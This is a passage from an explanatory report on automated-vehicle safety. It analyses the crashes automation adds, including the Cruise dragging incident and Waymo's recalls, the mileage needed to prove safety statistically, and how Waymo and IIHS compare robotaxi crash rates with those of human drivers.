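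| Physics | A child runs out from between parked cars, closer than the car's stopping distance | Lowers e |
| A technical or perception failure | The software misjudges how a bus will move | Raises n or lowers e |
| People's response to the vehicle | A driver runs into an automated car that brakes for no visible reason | Raises n |

A perception failure raises n only if a human driver would have avoided the crash. If the software misses a cyclist whom a human would also have missed, the crash would have happened anyway, and the failure only lowers e.

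### Crashes the vehicle cannot escape

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives the example of an automated car waiting at a traffic signal, with vehicles on all sides, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and almost instant reactions, the car has nowhere to go. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, a position from which every possible path ends in a collision. A robot can check its planned path to stay out of such states, but only if it can predict what everything around it will do. Designers of automated cars have to work with probabilities instead, and crashes happen when people do something improbable. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) adds that at-fault human drivers would go on running into automated cars, so these crashes would become less common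 only as people stop driving.

Automating every vehicle would not prevent every crash, because no car can stop instantly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car starts braking after half a second and slows at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 7.4 metres to stop from 17 mph but only 3.5 metres from 10 mph. If a child steps out 6 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits the child at about 11 mph. Whether a crash is physically unavoidable therefore depends partly on the speed the designers chose in advance.

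The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside was driving at 17 mph past a queue of five vehicles near an elementary school. A 9-year-old got out of the last vehicle, ran between it and the large SUV in front of it, and entered the road. The car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

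The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds. Waymo says the car performed as planned, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). NHTSA opened its own investigation and noted the school drop-off hour, the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles, which might have led a careful driver to go slower. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its account in March 2026.

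Children also run out in front of human drivers, so a forecast based on human crashes would have included a crash like this one. Forecasters who assumed that automation prevents all such crashes (e = 1) would have counted it as prevented.

### Why forecasters left added crashes out

Daimler's researchers ignored technical failures, and Fagnant and Kockelman assumed that malfunctions would be minimal. They had no driverless fleet whose crashes they could count, so any value for n would have been a guess, but zero is the most favourable one.

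Databases of human crashes cannot show how often automation would cause crashes of its own. The American survey assigned 2 percent of crashes to vehicles, but its investigators were looking for faults such as worn tyres, which automated cars can also have. They had no reason to include a category for software that misreads a collision. The databases also omit drives that a human completed safely but in which an automated vehicle would have crashed. They do include rear-end collisions and injured pedestrians, which automation could also cause, but the frequency of these crashes reflects human mistakes.

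The value of n for a given vehicle can also change over time. Philippe Crist and Tom Voege pointed out in *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018), a report by the International Transport Forum, a transport policy body linked to the OECD, that a software upgrade can radically change how a self-driving car performs. Such changes also complicate the statistics of any fleet's record.

### Braking for hazards that are not there

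A false positive is a system's response to a hazard that does not exist. Goodall describes how hard it can be to recognize one. Researchers at Virginia Tech recorded ordinary drivers and used the cars' sensors to pick out near-crashes. Some drivers approached a stopped queue at high speed and then swerved into an empty turning lane, a safe manoeuvre that looked the same as a near-crash in the data. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to watch video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm.

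The recall document that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, filed with NHTSA in 2024 lists several causes of unexpected braking in its cars. When a vehicle or cyclist suddenly came up close behind, the software could mispredict that road user's path, lose sensor precision at such short range, or react wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. The road user behind could then hit the car. In a police report, this would look much like the truck hitting a car that is waiting at a red light, and an investigator would probably assign the critical reason to the driver behind. However, the waiting car could not have avoided the truck, whereas a crash caused by a false alarm belongs in n, the crashes that automation adds. The rate at which driverless cars are hit from behind therefore does not show how many of these crashes automation adds.

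Most hard braking does not cause a collision. NHTSA's investigators reviewed 7,632 incidents and found 10 collisions, about one in 760, according to The Washington Times (2024). The rate is low because the drivers behind usually left enough room or reacted in time.

Designers can reduce false alarms by making the system slower to brake, but then it will miss more real hazards. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's engineers had programmed the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 to suppress planned braking for one second, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. During that second the system alerted the operator, who was supposed to take over. The car was travelling at 39 mph, or 57 feet per second. NTSB investigators gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch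 the road because she was distracted by her phone.

The next table uses invented numbers to show the trade-off. It assumes 10 real hazards per million miles, each of which ends in a crash if the system misses it.

| Braking setting | Missed hazards per million miles | False alarms per million miles | Crashes if 1 false alarm in 100 ends in a rear-end collision | Crashes if 1 in 20 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
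| Sensitive | 0.1 | 20 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Less sensitive | 0.5 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.6 |

The sensitive setting is better only when following drivers are alert. Forecasters who choose e and n separately can easily combine the sensitive setting's high e with the other setting's low n, which no real system could achieve.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan had both set off from a red light when the woman began to cross against the pedestrian signal at the far side of the junction. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, and oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan.

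| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider that possibility |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it, while it is doing 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
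| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The crash would not have happened without the Nissan's driver, who fled. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent concluded the robotaxi could not have predicted that the Nissan would hit the pedestrian. Koopman objects that the robotaxi's software was tracking a pedestrian stuck in a live traffic lane, then detected a car hitting her a few feet away, and could have treated either as a warning. Exponent itself found that the robotaxi would have avoided her entirely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

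A human driver who reacted only at that point, with a reaction time of 0.7 seconds and the same hard braking as in the earlier example, would have done no better and would still have hit her at about 17 mph. An attentive driver might have started braking two seconds earlier, on seeing the Nissan hit her. Part of the first impact therefore counts against e. Databases of human crashes also contain many similar collisions.

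The dragging was a separate failure. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. It began doing so a twentieth of a second after the car stopped, before remote staff could assess the situation. Exponent accepted that an alert human would have known something had happened and would have checked before driving on. It also found no hardware or software fault in the usual sense. The system worked as designed, but its designers had not prepared it for a person under the car.

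A simple crash count would not include the dragging, because it happened within a crash that had already occurred. Only a forecast that covers how badly people are hurt would include it.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives a rare numerical estimate for a single added hazard. After three weeks of reviewing its driving data and running simulations, the company estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles, or 1 to 10 such collisions per 100 million miles. Crashes of all kinds injure 74 people per 100 million miles in the United States, so if each collision injured one person, this fault alone would put n for injuries between 1 and 14 percent. The wide-reach example at the beginning of this report allowed 2 percent for all added crashes together.

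The recall covered software from October 2021 to October 2023, so Cruise had run this part of the system for up to two years before the crash exposed the problem. NHTSA later reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions, three with injuries, and reports that the car tried to avoid the pedestrian each time.

### School buses

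American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. From September 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, it sometimes wrongly classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, so the car moved out of the way.

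Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this behaviour. The fault therefore added nothing to n in the formula, although it brought cars close to children getting on and off buses. A forecaster could find human crash records in which a driver passed a stopped bus and hit a child, but could not learn from them that a change to a prediction method could make a whole fleet start passing buses within a month.

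After the recall, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on January 12, 2026, the car stopped correctly and sent a remote agent in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. Forecasts that subtract all human error leave out the mistakes of people who work for driverless fleets, which can also cause crashes.

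### One fault in every car

Automated vehicles that run the same software share its faults. Waymo's school-bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. One human driver's mistake does not make other drivers repeat it, although fog or a badly designed junction can lead many drivers to make the same mistake.

Faults like this can produce several incidents in a short time. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. A forecaster would find human crashes in construction zones in the records, but not seven similar errors in a day by what is in effect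 one driver.

Average failure rates can hide this risk. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars has one failure a day on average. If the cars fail independently, the chance of ten or more failures on the same day is about one in nine million. If a shared fault instead stops all 3,000 cars at once, once every 3,000 days on average, the fleet still averages one failure a day. Someone who watched this second fleet for a year would have only about an 11 percent chance of seeing a shared failure. Without seeing one, they would estimate the rate of such failures at zero.

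Power cuts and other outages can also affect many cars at once. On December 20, 2025, a blackout hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge of requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting in traffic. Waymo had designed the confirmation step for a much smaller operation. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, a problem that is hard to solve if the operator handles each car separately.

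*Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), citing Wuhan's traffic police, reports that more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the city on the night of March 31, 2026, some in heavy traffic, and that a few passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes. During the July 4 holiday gridlock in San Francisco, idling Waymos ran out of battery and blocked streets for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The formula does not count these events because stalled cars are not crashes. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) raises the worse possibility that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block roads during an earthquake, flood or fire.

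### How well fleet-wide repairs work

The usual reply is that when a company finds a fault in shared software, it can correct the fault in every car within days, whereas a driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving.

In 2023, after a collision, Cruise found that its software could misjudge the movement of articulated vehicles such as long buses. It had updated all affected cars by March 25, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* lists no other collision from that cause. Cruise also reduced its cars' hard braking through software updates, and NHTSA closed its investigation of the braking partly because of Cruise's data, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*.

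The evidence on Waymo's school-bus repair is less encouraging. Waymo updated every affected car between November 5 and 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair had worked, and found that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This counts in its favour, but schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation.

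The freeway recall followed a similar course. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve the cars' response to closures, but a month later the seven cars in the Bay Area entered construction lanes by another route. Waymo then restricted freeway driving again and released new software in June.

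Repairs are themselves software releases, and the school-bus fault began with a release. For a rough estimate of n over the long run, a forecaster can multiply three quantities: the number of serious faults that releases introduce each year, the fraction of a year each one lasts, and how much it raises the crash rate while it lasts. The school-bus fault lasted eight weeks from the first known incident to the end of the update. With four such faults a year, each adding crashes at 3 percent of the human rate, n would be

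4 × (8 ÷ 52) × 0.03 ≈ 0.018

or about 2 percent. The number of faults and the 3 percent are invented, and nobody has published a measured value for either.

Rare faults last longer because engineers have to see a fault before they can fix it. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would take about five weeks, on average, to encounter a problem that occurs every 10 million miles, and nearly a year for one that occurs every 100 million. A larger fleet encounters the problem sooner, but more cars have it while engineers prepare the repair.

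Some repairs also limit when and where the vehicles can drive. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, as the interim remedy for a recall of 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A forecast that uses the lower crash rate resulting from such a restriction should also subtract the excluded miles from the adoption share and count the crashes human drivers will have on the same roads in the rain.

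## How many miles it takes to test a forecast

A driverless fleet's crash record can test a forecast directly, but severe crashes are so rare that the fleet must drive a very long way first. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of driving 10 million miles without a death is about 90 percent, so a fleet's record of no deaths over that distance is little evidence that it is safer than human drivers.

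### The rule of three

Suppose crashes of some kind happen independently of each other at a constant rate of λ per mile. Over N miles the average number is m = λ × N, and the actual number varies around it by chance. The Poisson model gives the probability of seeing exactly k crashes:

probability of k = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

The probability of seeing none is therefore e^(−m). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians look for the rate at which so much luck would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−m) to 0.05 gives m = 3.0, and dividing by the distance gives

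95 percent upper limit on the rate = 3 ÷ N

By the rule of three, a fleet has to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, made this figure well known. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

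For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Goodall reports an earlier calculation of this kind by Bryant Walker Smith, who assumed one vehicle in a fatal crash for every 65 million miles and got 300 million miles. For heavy trucks the distance is 241 million miles, so nobody can check the deaths in Aurora's forecast until its trucks have driven much farther than they would in a pilot project.

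### Measuring a rate or proving an improvement

A clean record is the cheapest possible test, and a large fleet will not have one for long. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate to within 20 percent, which takes about 96 events. They then asked how far it must drive to prove that it is safer than people by some percentage A. If H is the human rate,

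miles needed = (1 − A) × (2.487 ÷ A)² ÷ H

The 2.487 comes from two requirements. A fleet no better than human drivers should pass the test only 5 percent of the time, and a fleet that is better by A should pass it 80 percent of the time.

| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no events, to show that the rate is no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
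| To measure the rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To prove a 20 percent improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Because A is squared, small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. A 5 percent improvement in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

The latest death rate changes these figures only a little. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from November 2026, estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of the year. At that rate, the three distances in the deaths column become 294 million, 9.4 billion and 12.1 billion miles. But the death rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second. In 2025 it was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the full year. At 1.10, the distances are 272 million, 8.7 billion and 11.2 billion miles. Safer human driving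 makes the test longer because it lowers the death rate that automated vehicles are compared with.

Fleet size has changed much more. Kalra and Paddock assumed 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Waymo's total rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June, or about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take less than a year and a half, but 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

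### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95 percent reduction. Those two figures imply about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. The expected number comes from police records and mileage in the same cities.

The results for each city add up to the same total. The expected crashes below are Waymo's crash rate for human drivers multiplied by Waymo's miles, and the actual crashes come from applying its published percentage reductions to them.

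| City | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Chance that human drivers would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 32 | 2 | Under 1 in a billion |
| Los Angeles | 10 | 0 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| Phoenix | 9 | 1 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | 3 percent |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | 15 percent |

Los Angeles and Atlanta both show a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes, but the Atlanta result is weak evidence. By the rule of three, observing zero serious crashes in Atlanta is compatible with an average of 3 over the miles driven there, which would be worse than human drivers.

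The count of 3 is partly luck. An average of 0.6 crashes would produce 3 or more 2.5 percent of the time, and an average of 8.8 would produce 3 or fewer 2.5 percent of the time, so the 95 percent interval for the average runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing by 58 gives 1 to 15 percent of the human rate. If the benchmark is exact, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is 85 to 99 percent.

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to test some of the forecasts. Fagnant and Kockelman assumed that early automated vehicles would be 50 percent safer than human drivers, and Malhotra and Nathens assumed 50 and 80 percent. These assumptions were all too low for serious crashes on the streets where Waymo drives.

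The count could still rise. Waymo includes a crash only if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA on a collision in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in June 2026. A speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. This may already be the one Phoenix crash in the count, or it may be a fourth crash overall. Even if the true count were 6, the reduction would still be at least 77 percent. The download files identify each crash by its federal report number and outcome, so outsiders can check which crashes Waymo has counted (Waymo, 2025).

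The Machine Record has three further reports of serious crashes since the end of June. *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes how that car then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo in Los Angeles. The other two are a September crash in Los Angeles, in which an SUV driving the wrong way hit a Waymo, and an October crash in Atlanta. If the police reports confirm all three, neither city's count of serious crashes will still be zero. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have driven about 70 million miles from July to October, and human drivers would have had about 15 serious crashes over that distance. The totals would then be 6 serious crashes for Waymo against about 73 for human drivers, a reduction of 92 percent with an interval of 82 to 97.

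### What the same miles say about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At Smith's rate of one vehicle in a fatal crash every 65 million miles, about 4.2 human-driven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. Smith's rate is a rough national figure from 2009 that includes freeways and rural roads, so this estimate is only approximate.

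Waymo's count should include at least one fatal crash. According to *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, on January 19, 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, killing a 27-year-old man. Because the serious-injury category includes deaths, the count can include at most three fatal crashes, unless a police report is missing.

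With one fatal crash, the interval runs from 0.03 to 5.6, so the fleet's fatal crash rate could be 99 percent lower than that of human drivers or a third higher. Over the same miles, human drivers would have one or fewer fatal crashes by chance about 8 percent of the time, and three or fewer 40 percent of the time. We therefore can't yet conclude that the fleet reduces deaths, even though it has driven enough miles to establish a large reduction in serious injuries.

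CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August. Police say a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The figures above do not include this death because it happened after the end of June and in a city outside Waymo's comparison.

A large improvement takes much less driving to prove than the 20 percent improvement in Kalra and Paddock's example. A fleet with no more than two fatal crashes in about 410 million miles has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers, with 95 percent confidence. A fleet that is actually 80 percent safer would pass this test 87 percent of the time. Waymo could reach that distance in early 2027. Each fatal crash beyond two would add about 95 million miles to the distance needed, even if the fleet did not cause it.

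### When the rate does not stay constant

The Poisson calculation treats the fleet as one driver with a fixed crash rate. Waymo's cars have run many versions of the software since 2020, so the 271.3 million miles give an average crash rate over all of them, but a forecast is about future versions.

Waymo pools the releases because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each part, and it points out that studies of automatic emergency braking also group different manufacturers' systems together. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the technology has achieved so far, but much less useful for judging a new release. Suppose Waymo replaces its software every eight weeks, after about 32 million miles. A release with five times the fleet's average rate of serious crashes would still have a 17 percent chance of finishing its eight weeks without a serious crash. People discovered the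 school-bus fault by seeing the cars pass buses, and a crash count would not have revealed it.

Restarting the count with each release does not work well either. Human drivers would have about 0.5 fatal crashes in 32 million miles, so no release would be on the road long enough to prove anything about deaths. Pooling miles across releases wrongly assumes that every version is equally safe, and restarting the count wrongly assumes that the safety of one version is no evidence about the safety of the next.

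New operating areas cause a similar problem. Combining cities with different crash rates leaves the interval valid, but the result applies only to that mix of cities. The San Francisco area has 30 percent of Waymo's miles and more than half of the expected serious crashes, so the 95 percent figure sounds national but largely reflects San Francisco. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them. Forecasters can't use any of the 271.3 million miles directly for freeways or snow.

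Crashes may also not be independent. If a shared software fault always produced crashes in pairs, N miles without a crash would limit the rate of pairs to 3 ÷ N, and the rate of crashes to twice that. Faults that affect thousands of cars at once could make the uncertainty larger still. Deaths cluster too, because one crash can kill several people, but this matters less. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* gives 39,254 deaths for 2024, only 8 percent more than the number of fatal crashes.

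Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known but warned that it is not, partly because it changes over time. *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), by the transport research group TRIP, reports that the US death rate rose from 1.11 per 100 million miles in 2019 to 1.34 in 2020 and 1.38 in 2021 before falling again. The 21 percent increase in 2020 is larger than the 20 percent difference that would take 11 billion miles to prove. An automated fleet with a steady death rate could have gone from slightly worse than human drivers to clearly better without any change to its cars.

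Random variation in the human figures hardly matters for Waymo's serious crashes. When Waymo tested this with its airbag crashes, the interval barely changed once the human sample exceeded 100 million miles, and the real sample covers billions. A systematic error in the benchmark would matter more, but the benchmark's figure of 58 expected crashes would have to be more than six times too high before the interval included the human rate.

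### Shortening the wait

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its miles and crashes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list by someone who worked on a Bayesian alternative, argues that nobody would develop an autonomous vehicle without taking many precautions, so a realistic test starts from the confidence people already have in the vehicle and measures how much the driving adds.

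One simple way to do this is to express the starting belief as a record of imaginary driving. A sceptic might start with one fatal crash over a distance on which human drivers would also have had one. A more confident forecaster, who trusts the simulations and the injury record, might start with one fatal crash where human drivers would have had five. Each then adds Waymo's actual record, with the 4.2 fatal crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance. For each of them, the table shows the fatal crash rate, relative to human drivers, that they are 95 percent sure the fleet is below.

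| Starting belief | Before any driving | After one fatal crash | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 300 percent | 91 percent | 149 percent |
| Confident forecaster | 60 percent | 52 percent | 84 percent |

With one fatal crash, both forecasters conclude that the fleet is probably safer than people. But the confident forecaster's limit moved only from 60 to 52 percent, so nearly all of that confidence came from the starting belief. The mailing-list writer makes the same point about real assessments, and adds that strong claims remain hard to prove. The writer's later work extends the method to changes in the car or its use, which could allow some of the previous software release's record to count toward a new one.

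Less severe crashes are the most obvious source of confidence because they are far more frequent. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, against about 1,024 expected, and the interval for the reduction is narrow, at about 79 to 85 percent. IIHS used crashes that people would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. Even over this much shorter distance, the interval is about 60 to 76 percent.

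Minor crashes are the most frequent, but they can no longer be used to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report every minor crash, but kept stricter reporting rules for some types than for others. No human crash data follow the same rules, so Waymo has dropped its comparison for all property damage.

Using minor crashes to predict deaths assumes that automation reduces both by about the same proportion. So far, the reductions are larger for more severe crashes. The IIHS study found a 68 percent reduction in police-reportable crashes, while Waymo's found reductions of 82 percent for injuries and 95 percent for serious injuries. If this pattern extended to deaths, a forecast based on injuries would underestimate the reduction in deaths. Waymo also argues that its cars avoid speeding, impairment and distraction, which are among the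 main causes of fatal crashes.

There is good reason to doubt that the pattern will continue, though. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 96 percent at intersections but only 48 percent in rear-end collisions. Its software can avoid the mistakes of a speeding or drunk driver, but it can't stop a speeding driver from hitting the car at a red light, as happened in San Francisco and Scottsdale. If a fifth of fatal crashes were reduced as much as rear-end collisions and the rest as much as intersection crashes, deaths would fall by 86 percent. If the split were even, they would fall by 72 percent. Waymo's injury record is compatible with either figure, though twice as many people would die in the second case.

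## Driverless crash records compared with human drivers

The 58 serious crashes that human drivers would have had over Waymo's miles are an estimate, because nobody can send human drivers down the same streets at the same times. Researchers calculate such estimates from police records and traffic counts, and the results depend heavily on the choices they make. Two careful studies of the same company's cars, for example, estimated the crash reduction in San Francisco at 35 and 90 percent.

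### Building the comparison

A retrospective study needs crash counts and miles driven for both driverless cars and human drivers. Most of the work is making the two sets of figures comparable.

The data on driverless crashes come from NHTSA, which has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021 under its Standing General Order. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), started with 1,692 records for July 2021 to December 2024 and found 977 separate incidents in them. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise had both reported some of the same crashes, as had Waymo and the contractor that supplies its test drivers. The researchers then reduced the 977 incidents to 736 by removing those that took place off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside as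 it turned into a parking lot.

Next, researchers have to apply the same definition of a crash to driverless cars and human drivers. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers usually call the police only when a crash does real damage. Three IIHS researchers therefore read each incident's written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They accepted an answer when two agreed and discussed the remaining cases.

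The result depends on the answer to that question. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the incidents over about 50 million miles, or about 7.4 per million miles, while human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 372 | 7.45 | 83 percent more |
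| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68 percent fewer |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88 percent fewer |

Teoh and colleagues use the middle row. They counted the doubtful cases against Waymo on purpose.

Waymo avoids most of this judgement by counting only crashes with an injury, a serious injury or a deployed airbag, which are easier to identify in both sets of records. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police records would not list the car as a vehicle in the crash.

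Towing is a poor test for this comparison, though it seems objective. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the federal crash reports of every operator and found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Damage alone would not produce that pattern, because the automated car is usually standing still when another vehicle hits it. Fleet operators tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if a person could have driven it.

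Human drivers also fail to report many crashes that they should. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police. Each reported injury crash therefore represents about 1.47 actual ones (1 ÷ (1 − 0.32)), and Waymo multiplies its human benchmark for injury crashes by that factor. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to 74 percent. The 32 percent is a national figure, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct for underreporting of airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. The IIHS researchers needed no correction factor, because their question already excludes crashes that people would not have reported.

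Then come roads and places. Waymo takes human crashes and miles from the counties where its cars operate, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. Streets within a county also differ in risk, so it divides the map into small areas and weights them by its own driving:

benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of the fleet's miles in the area) × (human crash rate in the area)

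Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet does 70 percent of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the right comparison is 4.8, the rate human drivers would have with that mix. If the fleet crashes 3 times per million miles, its crash rate is 7 percent above the human average for the city but 38 percent below the human rate for the same mix of driving.

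Finally, the researchers divide the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven, for both driverless vehicles and human drivers. They need a rate because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if it drives better. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet expanded, while its crash rate per mile had fallen.

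### The RAVE checklist

The agreed standard for these studies is the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation checklist, published as *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025). It grew out of a meeting in Washington in January 2024. Fifteen people wrote it, including four from Waymo and two from Cruise, whose vehicles are under study, and two from IIHS, along with university researchers and insurers, who check the companies' work.

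The checklist has 15 recommendations, grouped under quality of data and methods, transparency, and interpretation. The most demanding is to make the crash and mileage data comparable between automated vehicles and human drivers, including where and on what roads they drove. When bias remains, researchers should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated vehicles look worse. They should describe the fleet, period and operating area in enough detail for others to combine the results with later studies, and they should not apply a finding to other companies or crash severities without good reason.

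Researchers should report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, which is often misread. A fleet that goes from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes has halved its crash rate, while one that goes from 750,000 to a million has cut it by only a quarter, although both gained 250,000 miles.

Scanlon and colleagues' checklist does not specify which data or statistical method to use, so two studies can follow it and still give very different answers for the same city. Waymo has published an assessment of how its methods comply with the checklist, and says work is under way to turn it into an international standard.

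### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Over 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas, Waymo reports the following rates per million miles.

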